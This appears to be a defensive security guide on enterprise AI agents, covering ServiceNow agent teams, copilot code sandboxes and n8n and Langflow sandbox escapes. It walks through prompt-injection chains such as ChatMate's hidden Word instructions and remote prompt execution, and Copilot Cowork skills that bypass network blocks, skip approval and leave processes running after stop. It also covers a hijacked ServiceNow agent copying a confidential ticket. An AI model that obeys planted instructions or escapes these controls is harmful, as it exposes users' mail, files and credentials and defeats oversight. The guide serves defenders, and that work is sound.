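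ServiceNow's access check passed because both agents had the administrator's permissions, and the administrator was allowed to read the confidential ticket. ServiceNow did not check whether copying that ticket was part of the agent's task, which was to categorise a different ticket. Limiting the categorising agent's own tools did not help, because it could use the other agent's tools.

#### The settings involved

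Three defaults connected the agents: both language models that customers could choose supported discovery, agents published to the same channel joined the same team, and every published agent was discoverable. AppOmni reports that people often don't realise their agents are in a team. The table combines AppOmni's advice with related settings from the ServiceNow reference.

| Setting | Default | Safer choice |
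|---|---|---|
| Team | Agents on the same channel share one | A separate team for each task |
| Discoverable | On when someone publishes the agent | Off for agents that can change records or send email |
| Approval for tools | Chosen for each tool | Supervised mode for any tool that changes records or sends email |
| `sn_aia.enable_usecase_tool_execution_mode_override`, which lets supervised tools run without approval | False | Leave it false |
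| `sn_nowassist_va.router_redirect_va_agentic`, which controls agent discovery in Virtual Agent | The platform decides | `NEVER`, if Virtual Agent does not need agents |
| `identity.agent.role_masking.enabled` | Agents inherit all the user's roles unless this is true | True, with a short list of roles for each agent |

Supervised mode works better here than it did in BodySnatcher, because the request for approval goes to the real administrator. An administrator who asked for a ticket to be categorised has a fair chance of noticing a request to copy another ticket. Dividing agents into separate teams doesn't depend on anyone noticing, but a hijacked agent can still use the abilities of the other agents in its team.

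Role masking would probably have prevented the promotion to administrator if neither agent's list included the administrator role. It might not have prevented the copying, because an agent that manages tickets needs a role that can read them.

#### Whether the defaults are unsafe

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents had behaved as intended, and updated its documentation to explain the settings. Costello agrees that the behavior is not a bug in the AI. According to The Hacker News, Costello finds that alarming and considers companies that aren't examining their configurations "likely already at risk".

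ServiceNow and AppOmni agree that the attack works and that settings can prevent it, but they disagree about who should have chosen the safer settings. ServiceNow holds the customer responsible. There will be no patch, and teams that track only CVE numbers won't find the problem listed. AppOmni's criticism implies that ServiceNow should keep agents apart until a customer decides to connect them. Salesforce later changed its default after a similar complaint about PipeLeak.

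AppOmni has the stronger argument about the automatic teams, because they connect agents without anyone deciding that the agents should work together. But its test doesn't fully support its warning about companies already at risk. By its own account, the attack succeeds only when tools run without approval, and the property that overrides approval is off by default. In BodySnatcher, AppOmni found that ServiceNow's record-creating tool did wait for approval. AppOmni also has a financial interest in the warning, because it sells a product that monitors ServiceNow agents for this kind of behaviour.

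Customers have to act whichever side is right, because existing agents might keep their old settings even if ServiceNow changed its defaults for new ones. The administrator should list the agents in each team, find the most powerful tool any of them has, and assume that text read by any agent in the team could trigger that tool.

### The ServiceNow flaws of August 2026

Careful identity settings work only if the platform enforces them. On 27 August 2026, ServiceNow disclosed three flaws with the maximum severity score of 10.0, all of which an attacker could exploit without an account.

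- CVE-2026-18885 let an attacker run code in the platform. The CVE Program's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in GraphQL Composite Data API* (2026) places it in an interface through which programs query data, and credits Adam Kues of the security firm Assetnote with finding it.
- CVE-2026-18886 was an access control failure. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18886* (2026), which reproduces ServiceNow's advisory, an attacker could create or change data and gain higher privileges as a result.
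- CVE-2026-74820 was an SQL injection flaw that let an attacker read or change data in the underlying database, as INCIBE's *CVE-2026-74820* (2026) records.

All three were in the ServiceNow AI Platform, which Techzine describes as the layer on which ServiceNow builds its agents. The advisories do not mention agents, and the attacks they describe involve no language model. But someone who can run code or database commands on the platform may be able to bypass the agents' access lists and role masks.

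ServiceNow updated the instances it hosts and gave the updates to partners and self-hosted customers. It knew of no malicious exploitation when it published, but that offers self-hosted customers little reassurance. ServiceNow had disclosed another critical flaw, CVE-2026-6875, on 13 July, and a week later the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *ServiceNow security advisory (AV26-693)* (2026) noted reports that attackers were exploiting it.

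### A test with a record the requester may not see

An administrator can find out whose permissions an agent uses with one harmless record and two test accounts.

1. Create a record that contains an invented phrase. Give one account permission to open it, and confirm that the other account can't open it directly.
2. Ask the agent for the record from the account with permission. The agent should return the phrase. If it doesn't, it may be unable to find the record at all, and the next step would prove nothing.
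3. In a new conversation, ask for the same record from the account without permission.
4. Find both requests in the logs.

If the phrase comes back in step 3, the agent is using permissions the requester lacks. The cause may be the maker's credentials, a service account, an AI user or a script. Chen recommends that script tools use ServiceNow's secure query function because, unlike the ordinary one, it applies the user's access rules.

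The test passes when the log shows that the agent called the tool and that the database or platform denied access. A refusal in the chat is not enough, because the model may have refused without calling the tool. ServiceNow states that administrators can see where an access list or role mask stopped a run. If the log shows no tool call, the administrator should call the tool directly from the account that lacks permission.

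The log entries should also identify the requester, the agent, the tool and the record. ServiceNow keeps agents' plans, messages and tool calls in separate tables. The records of tool calls expire after 13 months, so a company that needs them for longer has to export them. If the administrator can't tell from the logs which test account made each request, an investigator won't be able to tell who made a request after an attack.

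An agent that always acts as the person asking will pass this test but may still be open to second-order injection, since that attack uses the permissions of someone allowed to see the record. To check for it, the administrator can use a privileged test account to ask a weak agent to do something outside its job, such as changing a word in a test ticket. If the ticket changes without a request for approval, another agent probably made the change, and the tool-call log should show which one. The administrator should repeat this check whenever someone publishes another agent to the same channel, because the new agent may join the team automatically.

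## Testing the sandbox in which a copilot runs code

An account's permissions limit what an agent can do through its tools. Many copilots also run code, which doesn't have to go through those tools. If the code can open its own network connection or read other files on the machine, limits on recipients and records won't stop it, so the sandbox has to block that access.

### Why copilots run code and what surrounds it

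Language models are unreliable at long calculations, so if the purchasing manager asks Copilot to total a year of supplier invoices, the model writes a short Python program. The code interpreter runs it and returns the result to the model's context. Lahav explains in Rubrik's account of the ChatMate attack that Copilot also draws charts, creates PDF files and processes uploaded documents this way. The model may have read an outsider's text just before writing a program, so the vendor has to assume that some programs will be hostile.

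Lahav found several barriers around Copilot's code:

- The code runs under an unprivileged account, which should not be able to change system files or control programs that belong to the administrator.
- The account exists inside a container, a group of programs that has its own files and can't normally see the rest of the machine.
- Network rules stop programs in the container from contacting the internet.
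- The container runs on a host machine in Microsoft's Azure cloud, alongside services that start and manage containers.

Microsoft says it starts each session on a fresh virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and deletes the machine afterwards. Microsoft also scans the code as it runs, and says that any attempt to gain extra privileges ends the session at once and alerts security staff. Researchers have tested several of these claims and found that not all of them held up.

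### Four grades of failure

People use "sandbox escape" for failures with very different consequences. A reviewer reading about one should look for what the code actually gained.

| What the code gained | What an attacker can do with it | What may still limit the harm | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator rights inside the container | Read and change everything in the container, and study the remaining barriers | The blocked network and the container itself | Eye Security's finding in Copilot |
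| Network access | Send out whatever the code can read, and receive new commands | The sandbox may hold only the files for one task | The code-interpreter attack in ReLeak |
| Access to the host | Control the machine under the container and use its network connection | Separation between different customers' machines | ChatMate |
| Access to the user's data | Search the mail, files and chats that the user may open | Only the limits on the user's and the agent's permissions | ChatMate and the Copilot Cowork bypass |

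An attack doesn't have to pass through these grades in order. In Copilot Cowork, for example, a script reached the network and the user's mail without taking over the host.

#### Root access that gained nothing

Root is the administrator account on Linux. On an ordinary server, an attacker who becomes root controls the whole machine. In a container, root may control only a few programs and the files for one user's request, and the vendor deletes them when the session ends. The attacker also cannot send those files out when the network is blocked.

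*How we Rooted Copilot* (Bernard, 2025) describes such a case. Bernard, who works for the European security company Eye Security, examined the Python sandbox soon after Microsoft added it to Copilot in April 2025. A program running as root relied on a file that the unprivileged account could replace, so Bernard could substitute code that then ran as root.

Bernard said this gained "Absolutely nothing!" The root user's folder was empty, the logs held nothing of interest, outgoing traffic was disabled, and Microsoft had patched every known way out of the container. Eye Security reported the flaw on 18 April 2025, and Microsoft announced a fix on 25 July. Microsoft rated the flaw moderate, which was too low for a bounty.

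That rating was reasonable for what Bernard could reach, but it depended on the other barriers working. The fix also left a similar weakness in place or failed to prevent a new one. Less than seven months later, Lahav reported that the unprivileged account could edit a start-up script that ran as root. Microsoft's monitoring should have ended the session when the code gained privileges, but Lahav gained root access in Copilot itself and kept the session running.

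Root access alone did not expose anyone else's data, but it made the sandbox easier for Lahav to study. Lahav learned from the container's network traffic that Copilot's code interpreter runs on Azure Container Apps dynamic sessions, a product that anyone can rent. Lahav could then examine the same environment from an ordinary Azure account, without Copilot's safety layer. Vendors should promptly fix flaws that give root access, even if they rate them as minor, because root access can help an attacker find the next flaw.

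#### Root access that exposed a whole account

Claude Cowork, a desktop agent from the AI company Anthropic, shows why the contents of a sandbox matter. It can run code in a Linux virtual machine on the user's computer. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic chose a stronger boundary for Cowork than for its coding agent because Cowork's users are less likely to judge correctly whether a command is safe. Anthropic says that the computer's own virtualisation software separates the virtual machine from the host, and that the machine has its own network filter and a separate account for each session.

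On Macs, however, the virtual machine also had a writable connection to the host's files. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* explains that only root inside the virtual machine was supposed to be able to use this connection. Researchers at Accomplish AI used a known flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to become root. The agent could then reach anything the logged-in Mac user could. The researchers named the attack SharedRoot and disclosed it on 23 July 2026.

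The researchers had given the agent access to one folder. According to Techzine, it could then read and change files outside that folder, possibly including keys and credentials for servers and cloud services. Root access was worthless in Bernard's test because the container held nothing else of value. In this case, the host's files were already connected, and only the check that the code was not root protected them.

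Accomplish AI estimates that about 500,000 macOS users ran Cowork locally before Anthropic's update and were potentially vulnerable. SOCRadar found no confirmed exploitation, and notes that the attack needed local mode, a vulnerable kernel and writable host files all at once. A company can check whether its staff use local mode, and whether the computers they use it on hold credentials for important systems.

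### ChatMate, from a document to the victim's assistant

An attacker with root in Copilot's container needed several more security failures to reach the user's mail. Lahav published the full sequence on 6 August 2026, after Microsoft had fixed it.

The demonstrated attack began when the victim uploaded a Word document that looked like routine business and asked Copilot to fill in some details. The document contained hidden instructions to run a program, and Copilot followed them, so the first defences to fail were those against indirect prompt injection. Lahav expects that an email or a link carrying a prompt could also have started the attack.

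Copilot's safety layer should then have blocked the program, but it assessed code by its apparent purpose, and Lahav had made the hostile code look like an ordinary task. The program ran under the unprivileged account and gained root privileges through the writable start-up script.

The container still had no internet access, but it could reach a service on the host that accepted requests without checking who had sent them. The service used a name from the request to decide where to save a settings file, but did not check that the file stayed in the intended folder or that the name field contained only a name. Because the service ran as root, Lahav could use it to write files on the host and eventually to run code there with full control.

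From the host, Lahav could not reach other Azure customers' containers. But the host could connect to the internet, because Microsoft had blocked network access only for the container. Microsoft promises in its documentation that the code interpreter's virtual machines allow no outgoing traffic, but the machine Lahav reached did allow it.

#### How the attacker gained control of the conversation

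At first, Lahav could send out only the files that passed through the sandbox, such as a document the victim had uploaded. Most of the victim's mail, files and chats never entered it. For about a week, Lahav believed the attack could go no further.

The missing step was to send prompts back through the connection to Copilot. Copilot reads the output of every program it runs, and the attacker had told it, in the hidden text, to treat this output as instructions. The attacker could type a prompt on a remote computer, and the program would return it to Copilot as output. Copilot carried out the prompt with the victim's permissions and passed the answer to the program, which sent it to the attacker. The exchange could continue until the conversation reached its turn limit.

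The sandbox escape provided the connection, but the attacker got into the mailbox because Copilot treated the program's output as instructions. If Copilot had treated that output only as data, the attacker would have reached only the files in the sandbox. A review of the container alone will therefore miss the flaw in how Copilot handles program output.

Lahav calls the result remote prompt execution, meaning an attacker can repeatedly send prompts to a victim's signed-in assistant, read the answers and choose what to ask next. Lahav acknowledges that Reprompt, the one-click attack on Copilot Personal, was similar, but notes that it used Copilot's intended internet access, while ChatMate created a connection that the sandbox should have prevented. The attacker in ChatMate also saw complete answers.

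Microsoft had fixed the flaws before Lahav recorded the public demonstration, so the recording simulates the connection to the attacker, but everything else in it is real. *Phantom Keystrokes* (Fiehler, 2026), a summary that Rubrik published for business readers, describes the attack as relatively easy and nearly impossible to detect. Finding the attack was not easy, since Lahav needed several separate flaws and at one point gave up for about a month, but repeating it would have taken much less skill. A customer would have had difficulty detecting it because the hostile code ran on Microsoft's machines, although Copilot's searches of the victim's mail might have left entries in the customer's own logs.

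#### Why the flaw reached beyond Copilot

*ChatMate*, a conference abstract (Lahav, 2026), places the service that wrote to the host in the image streaming feature of Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS), not in Copilot. Companies use AKS to run containers across many machines, and image streaming lets a machine start a container before the download finishes. The same service was present on machines that run AKS, Azure Container Apps and the dynamic sessions that underlie Copilot.

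A company could therefore have been exposed without using Copilot. If it ran a web application on an affected machine, an outsider might have been able to use server-side request forgery in that application to reach the vulnerable service and take control of the machine. The same weakness let Teams and Bing relay data in EchoLeak and SearchLeak.

Lahav counted five flaws, two in dynamic sessions (the path to root and the container's access to the host's network) and three in the shared service. Lahav reported the path to root and the flaw in the shared service on 10 February 2026. Microsoft fixed the first on 19 March and the second in mid-April. It paid $48,000 for the escape to the host, whereas Eye Security had received nothing for root access alone.

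Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-32193 Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, dated 9 June 2026, is easy to overlook because it lists only AKS as affected and doesn't mention Copilot. It rates the flaw critical, with a score of 8.8, and records no exploitation. The score is based on an attacker who can already run a container on the machine, rather than an employee who uploads a document.

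Microsoft repaired Copilot's machines itself, but the advisory requires companies with their own AKS machines to update their system image to version v0.20260213.5 or later. A security team that knows ChatMate only as a Copilot attack may conclude that it has nothing to install and miss the same flaw on another department's servers.

### Skills that bring their own code

An attacker who supplies a skill may not need to disguise hostile code, as ChatMate's author had to, because a skill can include scripts that the user expects the agent to run.

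Microsoft 365 Copilot Cowork, a cloud agent that shares a name with Anthropic's product, carries out tasks across Outlook, Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive with the user's permissions. Microsoft's *Application card* explains that each user can add up to 50 custom skills, which Microsoft does not validate. Cowork finds these skills in a folder in the user's OneDrive at the start of every conversation.

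Each skill can have up to 20 companion files. The card describes them as reference data, but other Microsoft documentation that PromptArmor quotes also mentions scripts. A reviewer who reads only the card might not think to look for code.

#### The Copilot Cowork network bypass

PromptArmor, which sells software for assessing the risks of AI products, tested a skill that compares documents for inconsistencies. In its scenario, the user had found the skill online and asked Cowork to check a contract against a proposal. One of the skill's scripts produced a genuine report, but also got around the sandbox's network block, fetched commands from an attacker's server, ran them and sent back the results.

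The attacker could read the user's Outlook mail, SharePoint files, chat history and plugin data through Cowork's connected services. The attacker did not need control of the host or a conversation loop like ChatMate's. The sandbox could already reach the user's data, so the network block was the only barrier between that data and the attacker.

Pressing stop in Cowork ended the agent's turn but not the attack, because programs that the script had started in the background kept running. Microsoft tells users in its card that they can pause or cancel Cowork's work at any time to keep it from going in the wrong direction, but doing so didn't stop every program the agent had started.

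Microsoft describes approval as Cowork's main safety mechanism. Cowork asks the user before it sends an email, posts a message, schedules a meeting or modifies a file. Reading mail is not on that list, and the script sent its results over its own connection, so the user had nothing to approve.

PromptArmor reported the bypass on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft had mitigated it by 19 August. Blocking the connection stops this route to the attacker's server but doesn't by itself end leftover processes, so a customer should test the stop button separately.

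#### Malicious skills without a sandbox escape

A skill can also do harm while the sandbox works as intended. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a test in which a skill contained instructions to collect links that let anyone download the user's files. Cowork put the links into a Teams message to the user. When the user opened the message, it loaded outside images, and loading them sent the links to the attacker's server.

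Cowork did not ask for approval because Microsoft had exempted messages sent to the user's own account, presumably since they seem harmless. Users had no setting to change this. The attack succeeded in all five trials. The harmful text took up five lines of an 81-line skill. A more capable model leaked more files because it searched more thoroughly.

Five trials with one skill are too few to establish a general success rate, but they show why a quick look at a skill is a weak check. A scheduled task makes the problem worse because Cowork then runs the skill repeatedly with nobody watching.

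An automatic scan is also weak evidence. PromptArmor's *Skill Accesses Deepseek Despite Copilot Cowork Admin Opt-out* describes a skill that sent questions, and with them company data, to an AI model that administrators thought they had blocked. Cowork's built-in checker gave the skill 100 out of 100 and rated its security risk low. The skill was not built to steal data, so the checker may have been testing for other problems.

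#### Poisoned skills

An attacker can also alter a skill that the user already trusts. *When Your AI Assistant Follows the Wrong Instructions* (Heil, 2026) reports on a talk in which a speaker from Altered Security demonstrated this against Copilot Cowork. The fictional victim, a chief financial officer, had a skill that summarised newsletters from a private Gmail account every morning.

The attacker first used phishing to get into the victim's OneDrive, then replaced the skill's instructions. The new version still produced the newsletter summary, but it also collected personal information from Gmail, including temporary login details and a credit card number, and saved it in a file. Cowork stores such files in the user's OneDrive, where the attacker could read them.

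Cowork only saved a file in its user's own storage, which it had permission to do. The attack did not require data to leave through the sandbox, and no CVE describes it. The check on the origin of the instructions failed. Cowork treated the file as trusted because of its folder, although someone other than the user had changed it.

The attacker already had access to OneDrive and could have stolen the files there without the poisoned skill. The skill added Gmail data, which the stolen access did not cover, and a way to collect new data each time the victim used it. According to Heil, the attack took much trial and error and worked for about two months, and Microsoft was introducing further data protection in Cowork. The attack is a realistic risk for people whose accounts attackers already target, but a company should deal with phishing first.

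### What to include in the review

The cases suggest six things to check. Only Microsoft can inspect most of the sandbox under its own copilots. Customers should read Microsoft's rules for security testing before trying to break out of the sandbox, but they can do some useful checks without attacking it.

| Item | What the customer can check | What only the vendor can check in a hosted copilot |
|---|---|---|
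| Shared services reachable from inside | Whether the company's own AKS machines have the fixed image | Which services the code can reach, and whether each one verifies its callers |
| Writable start-up files | File permissions in sandboxes that the company runs itself | Whether the unprivileged account can change anything that root runs |
| Outbound traffic | Whether a harmless request from the code reaches a company server | Whether the block also covers the host and every internal relay |
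| Leftover processes | Whether a harmless script keeps running after someone presses stop | Whether stopping a task ends all its processes |
| Credentials in reach | What the user's account and connectors can open | Whether the code can read credentials or use them through another program |
| Source of skills | Who wrote each skill, who can change it, and which scripts it contains | How the vendor scans skills and confines their scripts |

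#### Questions about the sandbox itself

The vendor's answer about shared services and start-up files should cover the whole class of flaw. Fixing one replaceable file after Eye Security's report did not stop Lahav from finding an editable script. A customer can ask whether the vendor now checks every file that root uses and repeats the check whenever it changes the sandbox.

The reviewer should also ask the vendor where it blocks outbound traffic, because a documented promise of "no outbound traffic" may refer to the container, the virtual machine or both. ChatMate would have been much less useful to an attacker if the host could have contacted only the few addresses it needed.

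Willison (2026) complains that vendors rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. He praises Anthropic for an overview of how it contains its Claude products, in which the company admits that many of its most surprising security failures have been in containment. Such a document gives a reviewer specific statements to test, but it doesn't prove that a sandbox is secure. SharedRoot became public less than two months after Willison's post.

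#### Two harmless tests

An administrator can test outbound traffic much as in the earlier image test, by using a test account with no real data and asking the copilot to run code that requests a page from the company's server. If the copilot refuses to write the code, the administrator learns nothing about the network. As with images, if no request reaches the server, that rules out only the direct route. Copilot would have passed this test before ChatMate.

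To test the stop button, the administrator can add a skill with a script that starts a background process and returns. The process writes the time to a file every few seconds for five minutes. The administrator starts the skill, presses stop after a minute, and later checks the last time written to the file. If the process kept running after the stop, staff need to know that pressing stop may not end an attack. They should report a suspicious run to the security team, which can ask the vendor to end the session.

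#### Credentials the code can use

Willison quotes Anthropic's principle that if credentials never enter the sandbox, "they can't be exfiltrated". This holds whether the danger comes from an attacker, a careless user or the model itself. InfoQ describes a test that shows why the model's judgement is a poor substitute for keeping credentials out. A phishing message persuaded an employee to ask Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fetch cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude Code did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The request came from the real user and looked plausible, so a check on the user's identity or intent would probably have passed it.

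Keeping credentials out of the sandbox is not quite enough, however, because code may be able to use a credential without reading it. The skill that reached the blocked AI model needed no key, because it sent its requests through the agent's own connection, which was already signed in. The malicious script in Copilot Cowork likewise reached mail through connected services. The reviewer should therefore ask what the code can do through those connections, and whether the vendor limits them to the current task.

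Customers can limit what is reachable through such a connection. PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026) recommends reviewing SharePoint access, keeping sensitive sites out of Copilot's search, and blocking plugins that can make changes in outside services. An administrator can also block downloads from a site, which would have disabled the download links in the Teams attack. But people could then open the site's files only in a browser, not in desktop Word or Excel, so this suits a small number of sensitive sites.

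#### Control over skills

The same guide advises companies to have an administrator review each custom skill before anyone uses it. Cowork does not enforce this review and loads whatever is in the folder. The reviewer should read the scripts as well as the instructions. Anyone who can write to the user's OneDrive can change a skill after its approval, so the company also needs to compare the current files with the approved version.

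Heil recommends monitoring the folder for changes and giving each skill an owner, as a company would for its own software. Private connectors, such as the one to Gmail in the demonstration, deserve the same scrutiny, since they give a company agent access to data that the company doesn't control. Users can share a skill with the whole organisation by changing one setting, according to PromptArmor, so an employee's experiment can soon run with many colleagues' permissions.

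Until a review process exists, administrators may find it simpler to make Cowork unavailable to executives, finance and legal staff, which they can do by group. They should also check other applications, because Microsoft's *Use OneDrive stored user defined custom skills in PowerPoint Copilot (web)* (2026) announced that Copilot in PowerPoint for the web would load users' own skills from OneDrive. Users will be able to turn off individual skills there, but employees may still run unreviewed skills even if their company has disabled Cowork.

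## Running a self-hosted workflow builder safely

A company that installs n8n or Langflow on its own servers chooses the isolation settings and decides who can reach the product, whereas customers can only test Microsoft's sandbox from outside. Mistakes can expose many other systems, because these builders hold passwords and keys for them. In March 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added a flaw in each product to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit.

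### What n8n and Langflow do

n8n connects other programs into automated workflows. A user drags blocks called nodes onto a page and links them. Suppose a purchasing team wants to automate applications from new suppliers. One node receives a web form, another asks a language model to sort the application into a category, and others add the supplier to a database and notify the team in Slack.

The workflow runs unattended, so n8n has to store the credentials for the model, the database and Slack. Cohen (2026), in *Zero Click Unauthenticated RCE in n8n*, calls the product "a credential vault by function" and cites n8n's figure of more than 230,000 organisations using it. n8n encrypts the credentials, but the n8n process holds the key because every run needs it. Encryption therefore protects the credentials if someone steals a copy of n8n's database, but not if an attacker can run code on the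 server.

Ready-made nodes don't cover every need. For example, dates from a supplier's form may need reformatting before they go into a database. For small jobs like this, n8n's *Expressions versus data nodes* recommends an expression, a snippet of JavaScript that sets a single value. Longer programs can go in n8n's Code node, which accepts JavaScript or Python.

Langflow is a visual builder for AI agents and document-search systems. Its blocks can contain Python code, and a typical installation holds keys for model providers, cloud accounts and databases.

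### Inspecting code or separating it

A workflow builder has to run its users' code without giving that code all of the builder's access. One way is to inspect the code first, refuse or rewrite anything on a list of dangerous constructs, and run the rest inside the builder's own process, which holds the credentials. This is fast, but code that gets past the inspection can reach everything the process can.

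The other way is to run the code in a separate container that receives only the data for the task and returns a result. Hostile code that gets past every check on its text would still find no credentials there, and it would need a container escape, like the one in ChatMate, to reach the builder.

An isolate falls between these two. It is a separate JavaScript environment with its own memory inside the same process. Code in an isolate can't access the builder's objects unless the builder passes them in.

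Stricter separation between workflow runs can require giving the sandbox more access to the host. Activepieces, another self-hosted builder, recommends isolates for enterprise use. Its alternative creates new operating-system boundaries for every run, but in practice the container then needs privileged access to the host. A reviewer should check what privileges the sandbox itself requires.

### n8n's expression sandbox and its repairs

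Until the summer of 2026, n8n's default safeguard for expressions was to inspect them. It parsed each expression into a syntax tree, a structured representation of the code, and looked for names that lead from ordinary data to the server's own functions. It also replaced dangerous objects with empty ones. Cohen (2026) considers the design sophisticated in *n8n Sandbox Escape*, but researchers kept finding ways around it.

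The table follows the main repairs. The versions come from n8n's advisories or copies of them.

| Flaw | Made public | What the check failed to consider | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68613 | December 2025 | Expressions could still reach the real server process | 1.120.4, 1.121.1, 1.122.0 |
| CVE-2026-1470 | January 2026 | An outdated statement changes what a name refers to | 1.123.17, 2.4.5, 2.5.1 |
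| CVE-2026-25049 | February 2026 | Code can reach the same property in several ways | 1.123.17, 2.4.5, 2.5.2 |
| CVE-2026-27577 | February 2026 | A dangerous name can appear in a position the rewriting step did not cover | 1.123.22, 2.9.3, 2.10.1 |
| CVE-2026-72765 | July and August 2026 | The body of a function written in JavaScript's short "arrow" form | 2.31.5, 2.32.1 |

According to Rapid7, a security vendor, the first flaw arose because n8n did not sufficiently isolate expressions from the underlying runtime. MITRE's *CVE-2025-68613* records that the patch added safeguards restricting what expressions could do. This strengthened the inspection, but n8n still ran the code in the same process.

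On 21 December 2025, Pillar Security, the vendor Cohen works for, reported a way around the inspection. The checks recognised several ways of writing a forbidden property's name but missed one. n8n deployed a fix within 48 hours. A day later, Pillar reached the same property by passing its name to a built-in function. The inspection looked for code that accessed properties directly and didn't examine the values passed to functions. CVE-2026-25049 covers both findings.

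*Achieving Remote Code Execution on n8n Via Sandbox Escape* (Nehorai, 2026) describes a different gap, CVE-2026-1470. Nehorai works for JFrog, which also sells security products. A JavaScript statement, long discouraged but still supported, can change which object a name refers to. The inspection treated a forbidden name as a harmless variable, but the JavaScript engine resolved it to the dangerous function.

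Version 2.4.0 of n8n contained nine security fixes, but Pillar found another bypass, CVE-2026-27577, on 7 February, days after publishing its earlier findings. The flaw was in the step where n8n replaces dangerous names with safe substitutes. That step covered more than 130 of the kinds of position where a name can appear but missed one, so a dangerous name in that position passed through unchanged. The nine fixes didn't stop it because they applied to later checks.

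CVE-2026-72765 involved arrow functions. Cohen had pointed out in February that one check ignored them. The July advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *GHSA-gv7g-jm28-cr3m* (2026), doesn't explain whether that gap remained or n8n had missed a different one.

#### Which version to trust

Published accounts differ on which n8n versions fix CVE-2026-25049. Cohen recommends version 2.4.0 or later. The copy of n8n's advisory in GCVE's *GHSA-6CQR-8CFR-67F8* (2026) lists 1.123.17 and 2.5.2, and n8n's *Security Advisory* on its forum adds 2.4.5. A later n8n bulletin covering several flaws lists 1.123.18, 2.4.8 and 2.6.2.

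According to n8n, a company that installed 2.4.0 on Cohen's advice would still have been vulnerable. A company that installed 2.5.1 to fix CVE-2026-1470 would still have been exposed to CVE-2026-25049, which required 2.5.2. When sources disagree about which version contains a fix, administrators should install the highest version named for their release line.

None of the versions in the table is recent enough today. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-86076* (2026) describes another escape from the expression sandbox, published on 8 September and fixed in 1.123.76, 2.37.7 and 2.38.2. The advisory for CVE-2026-72765 lists no fixed 1.x version, so 1.x users should either ask n8n whether that line received the fix or move to 2.x.

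#### Why lists of forbidden constructs keep failing

JavaScript offers many ways to do the same thing. For example, code can access a property by naming it directly, building its name at runtime, or passing the name to a built-in function. An inspector checks only the text of an expression, but what the expression does may depend on values that don't exist until it runs.

Ordinary values, even trivial functions, also link back to the built-in objects that JavaScript uses to create new code. The inspector has to block every path along those links, because an attacker can use any path it misses.

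JavaScript keeps old features so that old websites still work, and it gains new ones that an existing list won't include. Programming tools don't reliably catch these omissions. In CVE-2026-27577, n8n's type checker accepted an incomplete list of positions because the definitions it relied on omitted the same case.

A list of permitted operations fails more safely, since it excludes anything nobody thought of. n8n now has an optional feature that evaluates an expression directly only if it uses operations from a fixed list, such as reading a field or comparing two values. All other expressions still go to the full expression engine, so the feature does not limit what users can write.

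Cohen and Nehorai conclude that builders should not depend on inspection alone. Their employers sell security products, but n8n has since changed its product to rely less on inspection.

#### The isolated engine

n8n's *Expression engine* lists an isolated engine called `vm` as the server's default from versions 2.35.0 and 1.123.73. The older `legacy` engine runs expressions without isolation. n8n has deprecated it and plans to remove it. Socket's *expression runtime* page shows that the new design keeps each expression in an isolate and loads workflow data into it only as needed.

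There is some evidence that switching from the legacy engine to `vm` helps. A July 2026 n8n advisory, reproduced on Corgea's *n8n* page, lists the switch as a temporary measure against CVE-2026-65591, another bypass of the legacy engine. According to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-86083*, a further flaw published in September affects only the legacy engine.

The isolated engine has had a flaw too. GitLab's *GHSA-hx4h-vr3m-45vh* (2026) describes how an expression could reach and alter a built-in object belonging to the main process. The advisory lists the impact as denial of service, much less serious than running commands on the server. But `vm` has been the default for only a few months, so its track record is short.

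The change also doesn't cover the editor, which evaluates expressions in the user's browser to preview their results and still uses the legacy engine there by default. CVE-2026-86076 let one user store an expression that ran code in another user's browser. If the second user is an administrator, the code may be able to act with their session.

### Python and the execution mode

Python code in the Code node passes through a similar inspection, which code could bypass through CVE-2026-0863, a flaw Nehorai also reported. The inspection blocked almost every built-in function that can look inside objects, but it did not account for a change in Python 3.10 that made some errors carry a reference to the object involved. Code could use that reference to reach forbidden functions. n8n fixed the flaw in 1.123.14, 2.3.5 and 2.4.2.

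The harm from an escape depended on where the code ran. n8n runs Code node programs in a task runner. In internal mode, the runner is a subprocess on the n8n server and uses the same operating-system account, so an escape exposed the whole installation. In external mode, the runner is in a separate container, and the attacker would have needed another flaw to get out of the container.

n8n's *Set up task runners* calls internal mode "insecure by design" and advises against it in production. Yet n8n's *Task runners* page still lists internal as the default. On version 1.x, if nobody has enabled task runners, JavaScript from the Code node runs inside the main n8n process. An administrator who accepts the defaults therefore gets an arrangement that n8n itself warns against.

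External mode would not have stopped the expression flaws, because task runners handle only the Code node and the server evaluates expressions itself. A company needs a safe setting for both the Code node and expressions.

Other products have had trouble with sandboxes inside a language runtime. Underhill (2026), in *DEF CON 34*, reports that flaws in Pyodide, which runs Python within a JavaScript environment, affected seven products and could expose host resources. Anyone running several workflow builders should check which sandbox component each one uses, since a flaw in a shared component may require several updates.

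### Who the attacker is

Exploiting any flaw in the table requires an account that can create or edit workflows, which a stranger filling in the supplier form does not have. The more likely attackers are an employee or contractor who has such an account, someone who has stolen one, and the author of a workflow template that an employee imports. In the demonstration, Cohen hid the malicious expression in a workflow that appeared to score sales leads.

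Someone who can edit workflows can already use some of the stored credentials, but a sandbox escape gives them the rest, including those of teams whose workflows they can't open. It also makes the theft harder to trace, because the attacker can decrypt the credentials and use them outside the workflow builder.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Zero-Click Flaw in n8n Allows Full Server Compromise* describes CVE-2026-21858, nicknamed Ni8mare, as a maximum-severity bug that let hackers hijack n8n servers. Exploiting it required no login, so anyone who could reach a vulnerable server could attack it, and limiting editor access to a few trusted people did not make the server safer.

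#### What the severity scores hide

GitLab lists CVE-2026-1470 at 9.9, only a tenth of a point below Ni8mare, even though exploiting it requires an editor's account and anyone on the internet could exploit Ni8mare. CVSS counts an editor's account as a "low" privilege, even if a company has given it to only a few trusted people.

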